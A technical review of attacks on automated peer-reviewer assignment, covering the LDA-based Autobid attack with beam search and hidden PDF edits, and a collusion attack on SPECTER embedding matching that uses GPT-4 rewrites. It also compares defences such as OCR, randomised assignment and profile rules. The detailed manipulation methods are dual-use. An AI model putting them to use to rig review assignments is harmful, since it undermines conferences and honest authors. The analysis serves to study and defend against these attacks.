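EvaLDA moves a single topic. Getting a particular reviewer is harder, because the reviewer's place in the ranking depends on all the topics in the paper and on the other committee members. Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked this ranking in a simulation of the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attack edits a submission so that Autobid assigns it to reviewers the author wants, or doesn't assign it to reviewers the author wants to avoid.

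### How Autobid and the Toronto system score reviewers

Autobid extracts the text of a submission from its PDF file, drops stop words and cuts the remaining words to their stems, so that "attacker" and "attackable" both count as "attack". It then passes the word counts to gensim, which infers the topic mixture θ. Each reviewer has an archive of published papers, and Autobid infers a topic mixture for that too. Write a_rk for the share of topic k in the archive of reviewer r. The reviewer's score for the paper is the dot product of the two mixtures:

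b_r = Σ_k a_rk θ_k

The score is high when the paper and the archive concentrate on the same topics. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total score, given a fixed number of reviewers per paper and a maximum number of papers per reviewer.

Autobid follows the design of the Toronto Paper Matching System, whose code is not public. The Toronto system is far more widely used. Jovanovic and Bagheri (2023), in *Reviewer Assignment Problem*, count it among the best-known research systems for this task to reach practical use, and Microsoft's conference software includes it. But the two programs may score papers differently. Charlin and Zemel (2013), in *The Toronto Paper Matching System*, describe LDA only as an alternative. The score they routinely used needs no topics:

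s_r = Σ_v n_v log f_rv

Here f_rv is the frequency of word v in the reviewer's archive, adjusted slightly towards its frequency in the whole collection so that a rare word never gets a frequency of zero. This score is linear in the word counts, and its derivative with respect to n_v is log f_rv. An attacker who knew the archives could therefore compute the exact effect of any edit without running inference. Any difficulty in computing gradients through a topic model would not protect a conference that uses this score.

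The two kinds of score rank reviewers similarly. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Charlin and Zemel measured 0.926 for the top five at one machine-learning conference and 0.867 at another. Autobid may therefore be a fair stand-in for the Toronto system's rankings, but the two systems may not be equally hard to manipulate.

### Why some reviewers can never come first

Suppose a model has two topics and the committee has three reviewers, A, B and C, with topic mixtures (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The author wants B as a reviewer. If the first topic makes up a share x of the paper, the scores are 0.1 + 0.8x for A, 0.2 + 0.6x for B and 0.9 − 0.8x for C.

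| Share of first topic | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.26 |

A outranks B when the share is above 0.5, C outranks B when it is below 0.5, and all three tie at exactly 0.5, so no topic mixture puts B strictly first. Even a paper with exactly B's mixture, shown in the last row, goes to A ahead of B.

B cannot score higher than both A and C because B's mixture is a weighted average of theirs, seven parts A to one part C, which makes B's score the same weighted average of their scores. With any number of topics, some paper mixture ranks a given reviewer strictly first unless that reviewer's mixture is a weighted average of other reviewers' mixtures. This exception is less common when there are many topics, but it is more likely for a reviewer with broad interests than for a specialist.

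B can never come strictly last either. If the conference gave each paper two reviewers, B would always be one of them (except in the tie), so an author could not avoid B.

A real author only needs the chosen reviewer to rank among the first five of 165, which gives the author more leeway. But raising one reviewer's score can still raise a similar reviewer's score by more. For example, raising the first topic's share by 0.1 adds 0.06 to B's score and 0.08 to A's.

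A classifier could have the same problem if the weights of one class lay between those of two others. Training normally prevents this because it adjusts the weights until each class scores highest on most of its own texts. Autobid, however, takes its reviewer profiles straight from the archives, and no step ensures that each reviewer can score highest on some paper.

The word-count score of the Toronto system avoids the problem too. Suppose the three pairs of numbers are the frequencies of two words in the reviewers' archives. A ten-word paper that uses the first word eight times and the second twice scores −5.4 with A, −5.0 with B and −18.6 with C, so B ranks first. By Gibbs' inequality, a reviewer always ranks first for a paper with the same word frequencies as their archive, unless another archive has identical frequencies. B's difficulty in the example therefore comes from taking dot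 products of topic mixtures, and other ways of ranking reviewers don't necessarily have it.

### A loss for a ranking

The attacker names some reviewers to select and others to reject. The attack succeeds when every selected reviewer is among the five assigned to the paper and no rejected reviewer is. Eisenhofer and colleagues guided the search with a loss that falls as the paper gets closer to this goal.

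Each reviewer to be selected adds

rank_r × (1 − b_r)

to the loss. A reviewer in eighth place with a score of 0.30 adds 8 × 0.70 = 5.6. Moving up to seventh place with a score of 0.32 reduces this to 4.76.

Each reviewer to be rejected adds

max(10 − rank_r, 0) × (b_r − b_10th)

where b_10th is the score of the reviewer now in tenth place. A reviewer in third place with a score of 0.40, when the tenth has 0.25, adds 7 × 0.15 = 1.05. The amount shrinks to zero as the reviewer drops to tenth place, well below the cut-off.

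Each term of the loss includes the distance in rank, so the search concentrates on the reviewers who are furthest from where the attacker wants them. Once all the reviewers are in the right place, the loss becomes the negative of the margin, which is the gap in score between the named reviewers and the cut-off. Lowering the loss further widens the margin and makes the result safer.

### The beam search

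To choose words, the attack first works out which ones are typical of each reviewer. It gives word v the probability

Q_r(v) = Σ_k a_rk φ_kv

which is the chance of drawing v from a document with the reviewer's topic mixture. This is the reviewer-word distribution. For each reviewer, the attack keeps only the 5,000 most probable words.

To promote a reviewer without also promoting rivals, the attack picks a group of rivals ranked nearby. It adds words that are on the reviewer's list but on none of the rivals' lists, or removes words that are on all the rivals' lists but not on the reviewer's. It draws these words at random, favoring more typical ones. To demote a reviewer, it removes the first kind of word or adds the second.

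The search keeps eight versions of the word counts at a time. In each round, it draws 512 groups of rivals for a version and creates up to two new versions for each group, one with 128 words added and one with up to 128 removed. It runs LDA on the new versions, computes their losses and randomly chooses eight for the next round, favouring those with a low loss. The search can therefore keep a version that is not among the best, which helps when the best ones do not lead to further improvement.

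Coarse steps of 128 words suit a noisy or slow target, but they may change more words than necessary, so the edit counts from this search are an upper limit on how many edits an attacker needs against LDA.

### From word counts to a document

The search produces a list of words to add and remove, but the attacker has to submit a paper, and few edits to a paper change the count of only one word. For example, adding a reference to include a word from its title also adds the rest of the title, the authors' names and the name of the conference.

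Eisenhofer and colleagues handle this by searching for better counts, editing the document to approach them, then extracting the counts again and continuing the search from there. If the program cannot make an edit, it bars the word involved from later searches. The unintended changes are sometimes useful. New references often helped a selected reviewer further, perhaps because their titles and authors were also connected with that reviewer's work.

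Some of the edits change the visible text by adding references, synonyms, common misspellings or generated sentences. An author can pass these off as ordinary choices or mistakes. Other edits change the file so that the program extracts different words than a reader sees. These allow almost unlimited changes, but an author has no innocent explanation for them.

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested visible edits alone, allowing at most 30 extra references, 25 synonyms and 20 misspellings, with a little generated text. The attack succeeded on 40.75 per cent of 100 tasks, and on 67.13 per cent with four times that allowance. When hidden edits were also allowed, it succeeded on almost every task. Alternating between counts and document still mattered with hidden edits, since a single pass from counts to document succeeded on only 77.13 per cent of the tasks.

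These 100 tasks were easier than average because the researchers chose only tasks that the search could solve with at most 1,000 changes to the counts. In the main tests, more than half of the rejections needed more than that. Over all tasks, the success rate for visible edits would presumably be lower than 40.75 per cent.

### Results with full access

For the main simulation, Eisenhofer and colleagues collected 20 papers by each of the 165 members of the real programme committee and trained Autobid on them. As submissions, they used 32 accepted papers whose source files were public. The attacker knew the trained model and the archives. In the selection tests, the attacker had to move a reviewer ranked sixth to tenth into the top five. In the rejection tests, the attacker had to move a reviewer out of the top five.

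They repeated each kind of test with 100 combinations of paper and reviewer on eight separately trained models. The attack succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time and typically took seven minutes. Hill climbing, which draws words from the reviewer's topics, succeeded 92.2 per cent of the time, and copying words from papers already assigned to the reviewer succeeded 91.1 per cent. The table gives the median number of changes to the word counts.

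| Goal | Beam search | Hill climbing | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select a reviewer | 704 | 1,652 | 3,059 |
| Reject a reviewer | 1,032 | 2,255 | not tested |
| Replace one reviewer with another | 2,059 | 5,526 | not tested |

Unaltered papers averaged 7,649 words, so selecting a reviewer typically took changes equal to 9 per cent of the words, and rejecting one took 13 per cent. Individual attacks ranged from 9 changes to 22,621. Rejection is harder because the top-ranked reviewers share most of their topics with one another and with the paper.

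The attack also worked on other committees. It succeeded 99.62 per cent of the time on a second security conference with 120 reviewers, and at least 98 per cent of the time on committees of 100 to 500 people. The success rate fell when the author wanted several reviewers at once. Choosing four succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, but choosing all five succeeded in only 65 per cent and typically took 5,968 changes. Some of these attempts may have failed because no topic mixture could put the chosen reviewers in the top five, and others because the search missed a workable set of changes, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

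All the selected reviewers started no more than five places below the cut-off. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose nearby reviewers because a program analysis paper assigned to a cryptographer would raise suspicion. The high success rates therefore apply to reviewers who are already plausible, and are little evidence of how the attack would perform on distant ones.

These tests also gave every paper its five highest-scoring reviewers. At a real conference, papers compete for the same reviewers. In another simulation, with 200 to 1,000 competing submissions and at most ten papers per reviewer, the success rate declined slightly as the number of submissions grew. An attacker can compensate by aiming for a larger margin.

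### Whether LDA is more robust than a neural network

Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that LDA is comparatively robust, whereas a few changed words can mislead neural networks. Their attack made hundreds of changes, but to papers far longer than the texts in most attacks on classifiers. TextFooler changed 6.1 per cent of the words in full-length film reviews classified by BERT, or about 13 words out of 215. In fake news articles, which averaged 885 words, it changed 11.7 per cent, or about 104 words. The 9 per cent changed in the papers lies between these two shares.

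Comparing the share of words edited makes sense because the topic mixture depends mainly on the proportion of words belonging to each topic. A given shift in θ therefore takes about ten times as many edits in a text ten times as long.

The two sets of figures are also based on different ways of counting edits. Replacing a word counts as two changes in the reviewer attack, because it lowers one word's count and raises another's, but as one changed word for TextFooler. If all 704 changes came from replacements, they would affect only 352 words, or 4.6 per cent of the paper.

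The attacks also have different goals. On film reviews and fake news, TextFooler only has to flip one of two labels. The reviewer attack has to move one person above several others with similar interests, which would be harder even if the target were a neural network. But TextFooler may use only close synonyms, whereas the search behind the 704 changes could add any word because the edits could be hidden.

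These differences work in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which has the larger effect. A fair test would attack a neural matching system using the same papers, reviewers and permitted edits. Without that test, the results show that this attack on LDA takes many edits, but not that LDA itself is the reason.

### The reviewer words as a gradient

Eisenhofer and colleagues present their search as an attack that does not depend on gradients. Yet their reviewer-word distribution is itself a gradient, of a simplified model. The derivation that follows is not in their paper. With a single round, the surrogate formula behind EvaLDA estimates the topic shares as

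θ_k = (1/K) × Σ_v n_v φ_kv / N

Putting this into the reviewer's score gives

b_r = Σ_k a_rk θ_k = (1/(KN)) × Σ_v n_v × Σ_k a_rk φ_kv = (1/(KN)) × Σ_v n_v Q_r(v)

and with N held fixed, the derivative is

∂b_r/∂n_v = Q_r(v) / (KN)

Because the factor 1/(KN) is the same for every word, the reviewer-word distribution is the gradient of the reviewer's score, scaled to sum to one. This gradient holds N fixed, which suits an attacker who replaces words. If the attacker only adds words, the derivative is proportional to Q_r(v) minus the average of Q_r over the words of the paper. The ranking of words stays the same, but adding a word less typical of the reviewer than the paper's average word lowers the score.

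To lift reviewer r past a rival s, the relevant gradient for a word v is Q_r(v) − Q_s(v). The attack uses a cruder rule that excludes any word on the rival's list. Suppose "malware" has probability 0.010 for r and 0.001 for s, while "sandbox" has probability 0.002 for r and is missing from s's list. The gradient is larger for "malware" (0.009) than for "sandbox" (0.002), but the attack adds "sandbox" because "malware" is on s's list. Drawing many different groups of rivals makes this rule less strict, because "malware" is available again whenever a group leaves out s.

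The cruder rule also has the advantage that it tends to exclude words common in many topics, which the surrogate formula overrates, because those words tend to be on the rivals' lists too.

After drawing the words, the attack runs the real model on the altered counts, as many gradient attacks do with their shortlists.

An attacker with full access could use the gradient of the real model, because Autobid uses variational inference, which can be differentiated implicitly. As long as the reviewers' ranking stays the same, the derivative of the loss for selecting reviewer r is −rank_r times the derivative of that reviewer's score. One gradient calculation would score the whole vocabulary for one version of the paper, whereas the beam search runs inference on up to 1,024 altered versions in each round.

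No one has yet tested whether using the real gradient would save edits. Hill climbing ignores which words the rivals share, so its higher edit counts suggest that taking rivals into account helps, but they don't show what a gradient would add. Selecting a reviewer can take hundreds of edits, so the attacker would have to recompute the gradient regularly. The simplest test would be to keep the beam search but draw the words from the gradient instead of from the reviewer lists.

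### Models that differ each time

An author who lacks the conference's trained model can train surrogate models on the programme committee's published papers. However, training LDA twice on the same texts gives different topics, because training starts from random values and may settle on a different solution each time.

Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, measured how much the topics differ between models. They trained 20 models with 20 topics each on about 270,000 short notes that programmers had written about changes to the Firefox browser. They then grouped similar topics from different models and compared each topic's ten most probable words. In the most stable group, which concerned the reversal of earlier changes, two versions of the topic shared about nine of these words on average. In a middling group they shared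 about six, and in the least stable, a vague topic about updates and fixes, between four and five. These word counts follow from the study's average overlap scores. Longer texts or a different training method may give other figures.

This instability is a serious problem for an attack that targets a topic, because the topic may have no exact counterpart in another model. A reviewer's score is easier to transfer because it can be computed for the same reviewer in every model. The score sums the products over all topics, so the order of the topics doesn't matter.

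An attacker also doesn't need the topics to be correct. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 artificial text collections from known topics and trained 50 models on each. The models generally resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics. They warn users not to treat agreement between models as evidence that the topics are correct. Agreement is enough for an attacker, though, because a surrogate only has to match the conference's model, including its mistakes.

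Eisenhofer and colleagues trained up to eight surrogates and attacked them at once. The search takes candidate words from each surrogate, adds up the losses and continues until the paper succeeds on every one. Its target margin is 0.16, instead of the 0.02 used with full access. With eight surrogates, the altered papers had success rates of up to 90 per cent for selecting a reviewer and 81 per cent for rejecting one, on models the attacker had never seen.

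Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the surrogates were trained on the same papers as the conference's model. The success rate was 78.0 per cent when all the papers matched and 82.8 per cent when none did. Models trained on the same papers differed about as much as models trained on different papers by the same reviewers, so having the exact training papers gave the attacker no advantage.

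In a further test, each of 100 altered papers was tried on eight newly trained models. 96 per cent of the papers succeeded on at least four models, and 34 per cent on all eight. An author faces only one model, so the average success rate matters more than success on all eight. Some of the papers already got the wanted reviewer on some models before they were altered, so the edits did not cause every success.

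This robustness requires a very large number of edits. The median rose from 1,990 changes with one surrogate to 7,556 with eight, almost as many as there are words in an average paper. Only hidden edits make so many changes possible, and the researchers used them in all the tests without access to the model. They report no success rate for an author who lacks the model and makes only visible edits, which is probably the most realistic case.

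### What readers noticed

Eisenhofer and colleagues also checked whether people would notice the changes. They gave 21 security researchers one paper each, either an original or a version altered within the basic allowance. The participants wrote a short review without knowing the purpose of the study, and the team then asked them how likely it was that someone had manipulated the paper.

Altered and original papers received similar ratings for organisation, writing and references. One of the 12 people with an altered paper suspected manipulation, but for reasons unrelated to the edits. Two of the nine people with an original paper also suspected manipulation.

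The study is small. If readers could detect 30 per cent of altered papers, a group of 12 would still find one or none about 8 per cent of the time. Of the 21 participants, 15 were doctoral students and seven had never written a review. The study also covers only papers with limited edits, so it does not show that readers would overlook thousands of changes in the visible text.

### Text recognition and other defences

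Hidden edits work because they change the text the program extracts from the file without changing the page the reviewer sees. A conference can block them by turning each page into an image and recovering the text with optical character recognition. When Eisenhofer and colleagues did this, the hidden edits failed completely, but attacks through the visible text worked as well as before.

Recognition took 56 seconds per paper, compared with 0.14 seconds for ordinary extraction. For 3,000 submissions, that is about 47 hours on one machine instead of seven minutes. The extra time is manageable because a conference has several days to assign reviewers and can spread the work over many machines. Checks that need less computation can catch particular tricks, for example by flagging unusual character encodings or looking up every reference in an online database.

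According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), most conferences forbid hidden instructions for AI reviewers and reject without review any paper found to contain them. An author who hides words to influence the assignment would run a similar risk, which adds a deterrent.

Visible edits are harder to stop, because a superfluous reference or a misspelling does not prove manipulation. A conference can instead make the assignment depend less on the text. For the NIPS conference in 2010, Charlin and Zemel combined the text scores with reviewers' bids on about eight papers each, and gave senior committee members ranked lists to choose from. An altered paper could move a reviewer up a list, but the senior members still made the choice. However, Jovanovic and Bagheri note that few reviewers are willing to bid, and that many who do give up partway through a long list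 of papers.

Conferences could also assign reviewers partly at random. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention earlier work by Jecmen and others that does this to limit collusion between authors and reviewers. If a conference capped the chance of any pairing at one half, even a perfect attack would get the wanted reviewer at most half the time. The cap would also separate some papers from their best reviewers.

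The instability of LDA already gives some protection, because it meant the attacker had to change nearly four times as many words to succeed against eight surrogates as against one. A common remedy for instability might weaken that protection. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) proposes training several models and keeping the one most similar to all the others. A conference that did this would get more dependable topics, but an attacker could apply the same rule to the surrogates and would probably get a closer match to the conference's model.

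## Reviewer matching by text embeddings: gradients available, other methods used

Large machine-learning conferences now mostly match papers to reviewers with neural text embeddings, and anyone who has the model can compute its gradients. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2024) describes an attack on such a system that doesn't use gradients. The attack helps to show whether attackers avoid gradients because they can't get them or because they don't need them.

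### From topic shares to a vector

The system they attacked uses SPECTER, a transformer that turns a paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it to place two papers close together when one cites the other. Unlike a topic share in LDA, a single entry of this vector has no human-readable meaning. SPECTER also accounts for word order and computes the vector in a single forward pass.

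Attackers also benefit because conferences that use SPECTER all run the same model, whose weights are public. Eisenhofer and colleagues had to train surrogate models because they didn't have the conference's own LDA model. With SPECTER, the attacker lacks only the current list of reviewers, and many conferences publish the previous year's list.

If v is the vector of the submission and u is the vector of one of the reviewer's past papers, their similarity is the cosine

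s = (v · u) / (|v| |u|)

A reviewer's profile contains up to ten recent papers by default. The conference uses either the highest or the mean of these papers' similarities to the submission.

The derivative of s with respect to v is

∂s/∂v = (1/|v|) × (u/|u| − s v/|v|)

For example, if v = (1, 0) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6 and the gradient is (0, 0.8). Moving v to (1, 0.08) should raise the similarity by 0.064, and the actual rise is 0.062. Backpropagation carries this gradient from v to the words of the abstract, where HotFlip's first-order estimate can score every possible swap. Su and colleagues had already used such swaps against dense retrievers, which also compare text vectors. The obstacle both groups described for LDA is therefore absent here.

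### How the author and the reviewer collude

In this attack, an author and a reviewer work together to get the author's paper assigned to that reviewer. Many conferences let reviewers choose which of their papers appear in their profile, so the reviewer hides all but the one most similar to the submission.

The author then changes the abstract, but not the title, in two stages. In the first, a language model (a 2024 version of GPT-4) adds a sentence that connects the submission to the subject of the reviewer's paper. It writes five versions, and the author keeps the one with the highest similarity.

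The second stage adds keywords from the reviewer's paper. A program tries each word of that paper's title and abstract at the end of the submission's abstract and keeps the one that raises the similarity most. Once it has chosen five words this way, the language model works them into the text, and the program chooses five more for the altered abstract. Smaller batches over more rounds worked better in tests, probably because each edit changes which words help next.

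The keywords don't have to keep their meaning. One reviewer's paper used "manifold", "flow" and "discrepancy" as mathematical terms. The altered abstract said that the importance of privacy had "increased manifold", and also used the other two words in everyday senses. SPECTER still scored the two papers as more similar than before the change.

### From 101st place to first

Hsieh and colleagues tested the attack on 3,218 accepted papers and 7,900 reviewers from NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the tests started with a reviewer ranked 101st for the paper. OpenReview, the platform that many of these conferences use, sets the score to zero below 100th place, so such a reviewer would be very unlikely to get the paper. These are the success rates for the fully automatic attack, from 300 pairs of papers and reviewers for the second row and 100 for each of the others:

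| Starting rank | Reached first place | Reached top three | Reached top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| 101 | 74% | 89% | 93% |
| 501 | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| 1,001 | 48% | 63% | 67% |

In one case, the submission was about connecting language models to image models, and the reviewer's paper was about robots that search for objects. The altered abstract mentioned as background that models of this kind help robots find an object, such as a sink, in an unfamiliar place. With this addition and the reduced profile, the reviewer's rank rose from 101st to first.

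Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the attack works whether or not the two people study similar topics. That goes too far, because a reviewer ranked 1,001st out of 7,900 is among the closest 13 per cent. The reviewers in the LDA attack started in sixth to tenth place out of 165, or in the top 4 to 6 per cent. By percentile, a NeurIPS reviewer in 101st place, in the top 1.3 per cent, started closer to the paper than they did.

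The tests also count a high rank as success, without running the final assignment. Conflicts of interest and reviewers' workload limits could still prevent some of these matches.

### How much the profile contributes

Hiding papers makes a large difference when the conference uses the mean. If m is the average of the vectors of the reviewer's papers, each scaled to length one, then the mean similarity is (v/|v|) · m, which can't exceed the length of m. For a reviewer with two papers whose similarity is 0.6, m has length 0.89, so no abstract can score above 0.89. Hiding one of the papers raises the maximum to 1.

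Under the maximum, hiding papers gains the reviewer nothing, because the closest paper already sets the score. Hiding papers did help in the main tests, so those tests must have used the mean. The table compares the results for reviewers who started in 101st place:

| Score | Profile | Abstract | Reached top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | closest paper only | unchanged | 41% |
| Mean | all papers | altered | 32% |
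| Mean | closest paper only | altered | 93% |
| Maximum | all papers | altered | 49% |

Most conferences prefer the maximum because it matches honest reviewers more accurately, so 49 per cent is a better guide for them than 93 per cent. But the 49 per cent figure may be somewhat low, because the program in that test drew its themes and keywords from the whole profile. An attacker could target only the closest paper without hiding the others.

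### Why the attack did without gradients

Hsieh and colleagues describe their keyword search as one simple way to use the public weights, and do not discuss gradients directly. They say that more sophisticated attacks are possible but that simple methods already succeed.

One reason may be that the search is small. A title and abstract might contain 150 different words, so choosing ten keywords takes about 1,500 runs of the model, which is practical on an ordinary computer. A gradient would save far more time in a search over the whole vocabulary.

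But most swaps in such a search would be useless to an author who needs a readable abstract. Even some words from the reviewer's own paper, such as "Riemannian", did not fit anywhere in the submission. A gradient also estimates the effect of small changes to existing text, whereas the first stage adds a whole sentence. A language model can write that sentence directly, and the attacker can measure its effect exactly with one run.

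The edits in this attack are limited mainly by what an author could plausibly write, not by a lack of information about the model. That limit still gives the conference little protection. In a more realistic test, the researchers checked every edit by hand for 25 pairs on topics they knew. They added up to three sentences and stopped once the wanted reviewer ranked first among the previous year's reviewers. The reviewer reached first place in 76 per cent of cases and the top five in 92 per cent, about the same as with the automatic attack.

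The attack failed to move reviewers from 1,001st place into the top five a third of the time. Either no readable abstract would have worked, or the search failed to find one. Running a gradient search on the failed cases, with the same limits on the text, would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Rewriting a paper can also change an automated reviewer's decision. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a single rewrite by a language model, with no gradient or search, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

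### The check with human readers

Honest reviewers may also receive the altered paper, so Hsieh and colleagues asked 58 researchers to skim two papers each and answer short questions about the abstracts. The participants didn't know the purpose of the study. A language model paraphrased the abstracts in the control group, so that participants couldn't identify the altered ones by the model's writing style alone.

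Readers called 24.2 per cent of the altered abstracts inconsistent with the paper, compared with 6.3 per cent of the controls. They also called more of the altered abstracts incoherent (25.8 against 14.6 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. No reader suspected manipulation.

The edits were therefore noticeable, but readers took them for poor writing. A real author could probably do better, because these abstracts came from the automatic attack with extra keywords, and the rest of each paper was unchanged. An author might even keep reviewers from seeing the altered abstract, because conferences compute the similarity from an abstract that authors type into a web form, while reviewers mostly read the one in the PDF. Conferences could prevent this by comparing the two abstracts automatically.

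### Defences and their costs

Hsieh and colleagues recommend requiring more papers in each profile. The attack succeeded less often as they raised the minimum from one paper to ten. This requirement disadvantages honest reviewers who have changed fields and want to leave out their older work.

They also recommend the mean over the maximum, but their results support this only if reviewers can't cut down their profiles. When reviewers could do so, the attack reached the top five in 93 per cent of cases under the mean. They suggest the 75th percentile of the similarities as a compromise. In a profile of ten papers, an abstract that closely matches only one of them barely changes this percentile.

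Like Eisenhofer and colleagues, they also mention partly random assignment. AAAI, which runs a large AI conference, describes an assignment program that caps the probability of each pairing and can include terms that discourage collusion. Some other conferences have stopped asking reviewers to bid for papers, on the assumption that text scores are harder to manipulate. Bids are easy to misuse. In a simulation in *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), reviewers ranked 16th to 31st for a paper raised their chance of getting it from zero to over 70 per cent by bidding only for that paper.

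Hsieh and colleagues reported their findings to the conference platform before publication. They say the platform has since added safeguards, which a major AI conference has used.

### What conferences and observatories use now

OpenReview's guide for conferences with more than 2,000 submissions, *Computing Affinity Scores and Conflicts for large venues*, recommends combining two newer embedding models, SPECTER2 and SciNCL. It also explains how to account for publications that reviewers have excluded from their profiles. In preliminary tests, Hsieh and colleagues found weaknesses in SPECTER2 similar to those in the original SPECTER. The medical-imaging conference MICCAI used OpenReview's matching in 2026, and ICML, a large machine-learning conference, combined text scores with reviewers' bids.

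Other methods remain common in astronomy, where observatories must find reviewers for telescope time proposals. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 435 proposals to the European Southern Observatory (ESO). Each proposal's team had nominated one of its members as a reviewer, so a good method should rank that person highly for the team's own proposal.

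| Method | In use at | Team's own reviewer in top 25 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Space Telescope Science Institute, Toronto system | 79.5% | 4 |
| SentenceTransformer embeddings | – | 71.0% | 7 |
| Keywords | ESO | 70.3% | 9 |
| SPECTER2 embeddings | OpenReview, in combination | 63.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 51.5% | 24 |
| LDA with 50 topics | ALMA | 50.3% | 24 |

TF-IDF compares texts by their word counts, giving rare words more weight. Its score is an explicit function of those counts, so it also has a simple derivative.

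ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, is the clearest example of a topic model still in use. It introduced LDA matching in 2023 (Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah, 2024, *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy*). Each team nominates a member to review ten other proposals. The observatory uses gensim to train LDA on its archive of 17,051 proposals. It then averages the topic mixtures of each reviewer's own proposals and compares the average with each new proposal's mixture by cosine similarity. The share of reviewers who reported expertise in their assigned proposals rose by 20 percentage points.

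Carpenter and colleagues chose LDA because it matched proposals within the same scientific category slightly more often than TF-IDF did. Its poor result in the ESO comparison doesn't necessarily contradict this. ALMA uses the scientific case as well as the abstract, whereas the ESO test used only abstracts of at most 176 words, which give LDA little text to analyze. Finding one particular person also requires finer distinctions than finding the right category.

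Nobody appears to have published an attack on ALMA's system. An attacker with the trained model could compute the derivative of θ as for Autobid, which also uses gensim. In the attack on Autobid, reviewer B, with the topic mixture (0.8, 0.2), could never rank first. The cosine score removes this problem, because a proposal with exactly B's mixture scores 1.00 with B and 0.99 with A.

A colluding reviewer at ALMA can't hide old proposals but could change their profile by wording a new proposal differently, because the profile is an average that includes the current round. With three earlier proposals, the new one would make up a quarter of the profile. Collusion would also have less effect than at a conference, because each proposal has ten reviewers and ALMA blocks assignments between known close collaborators.
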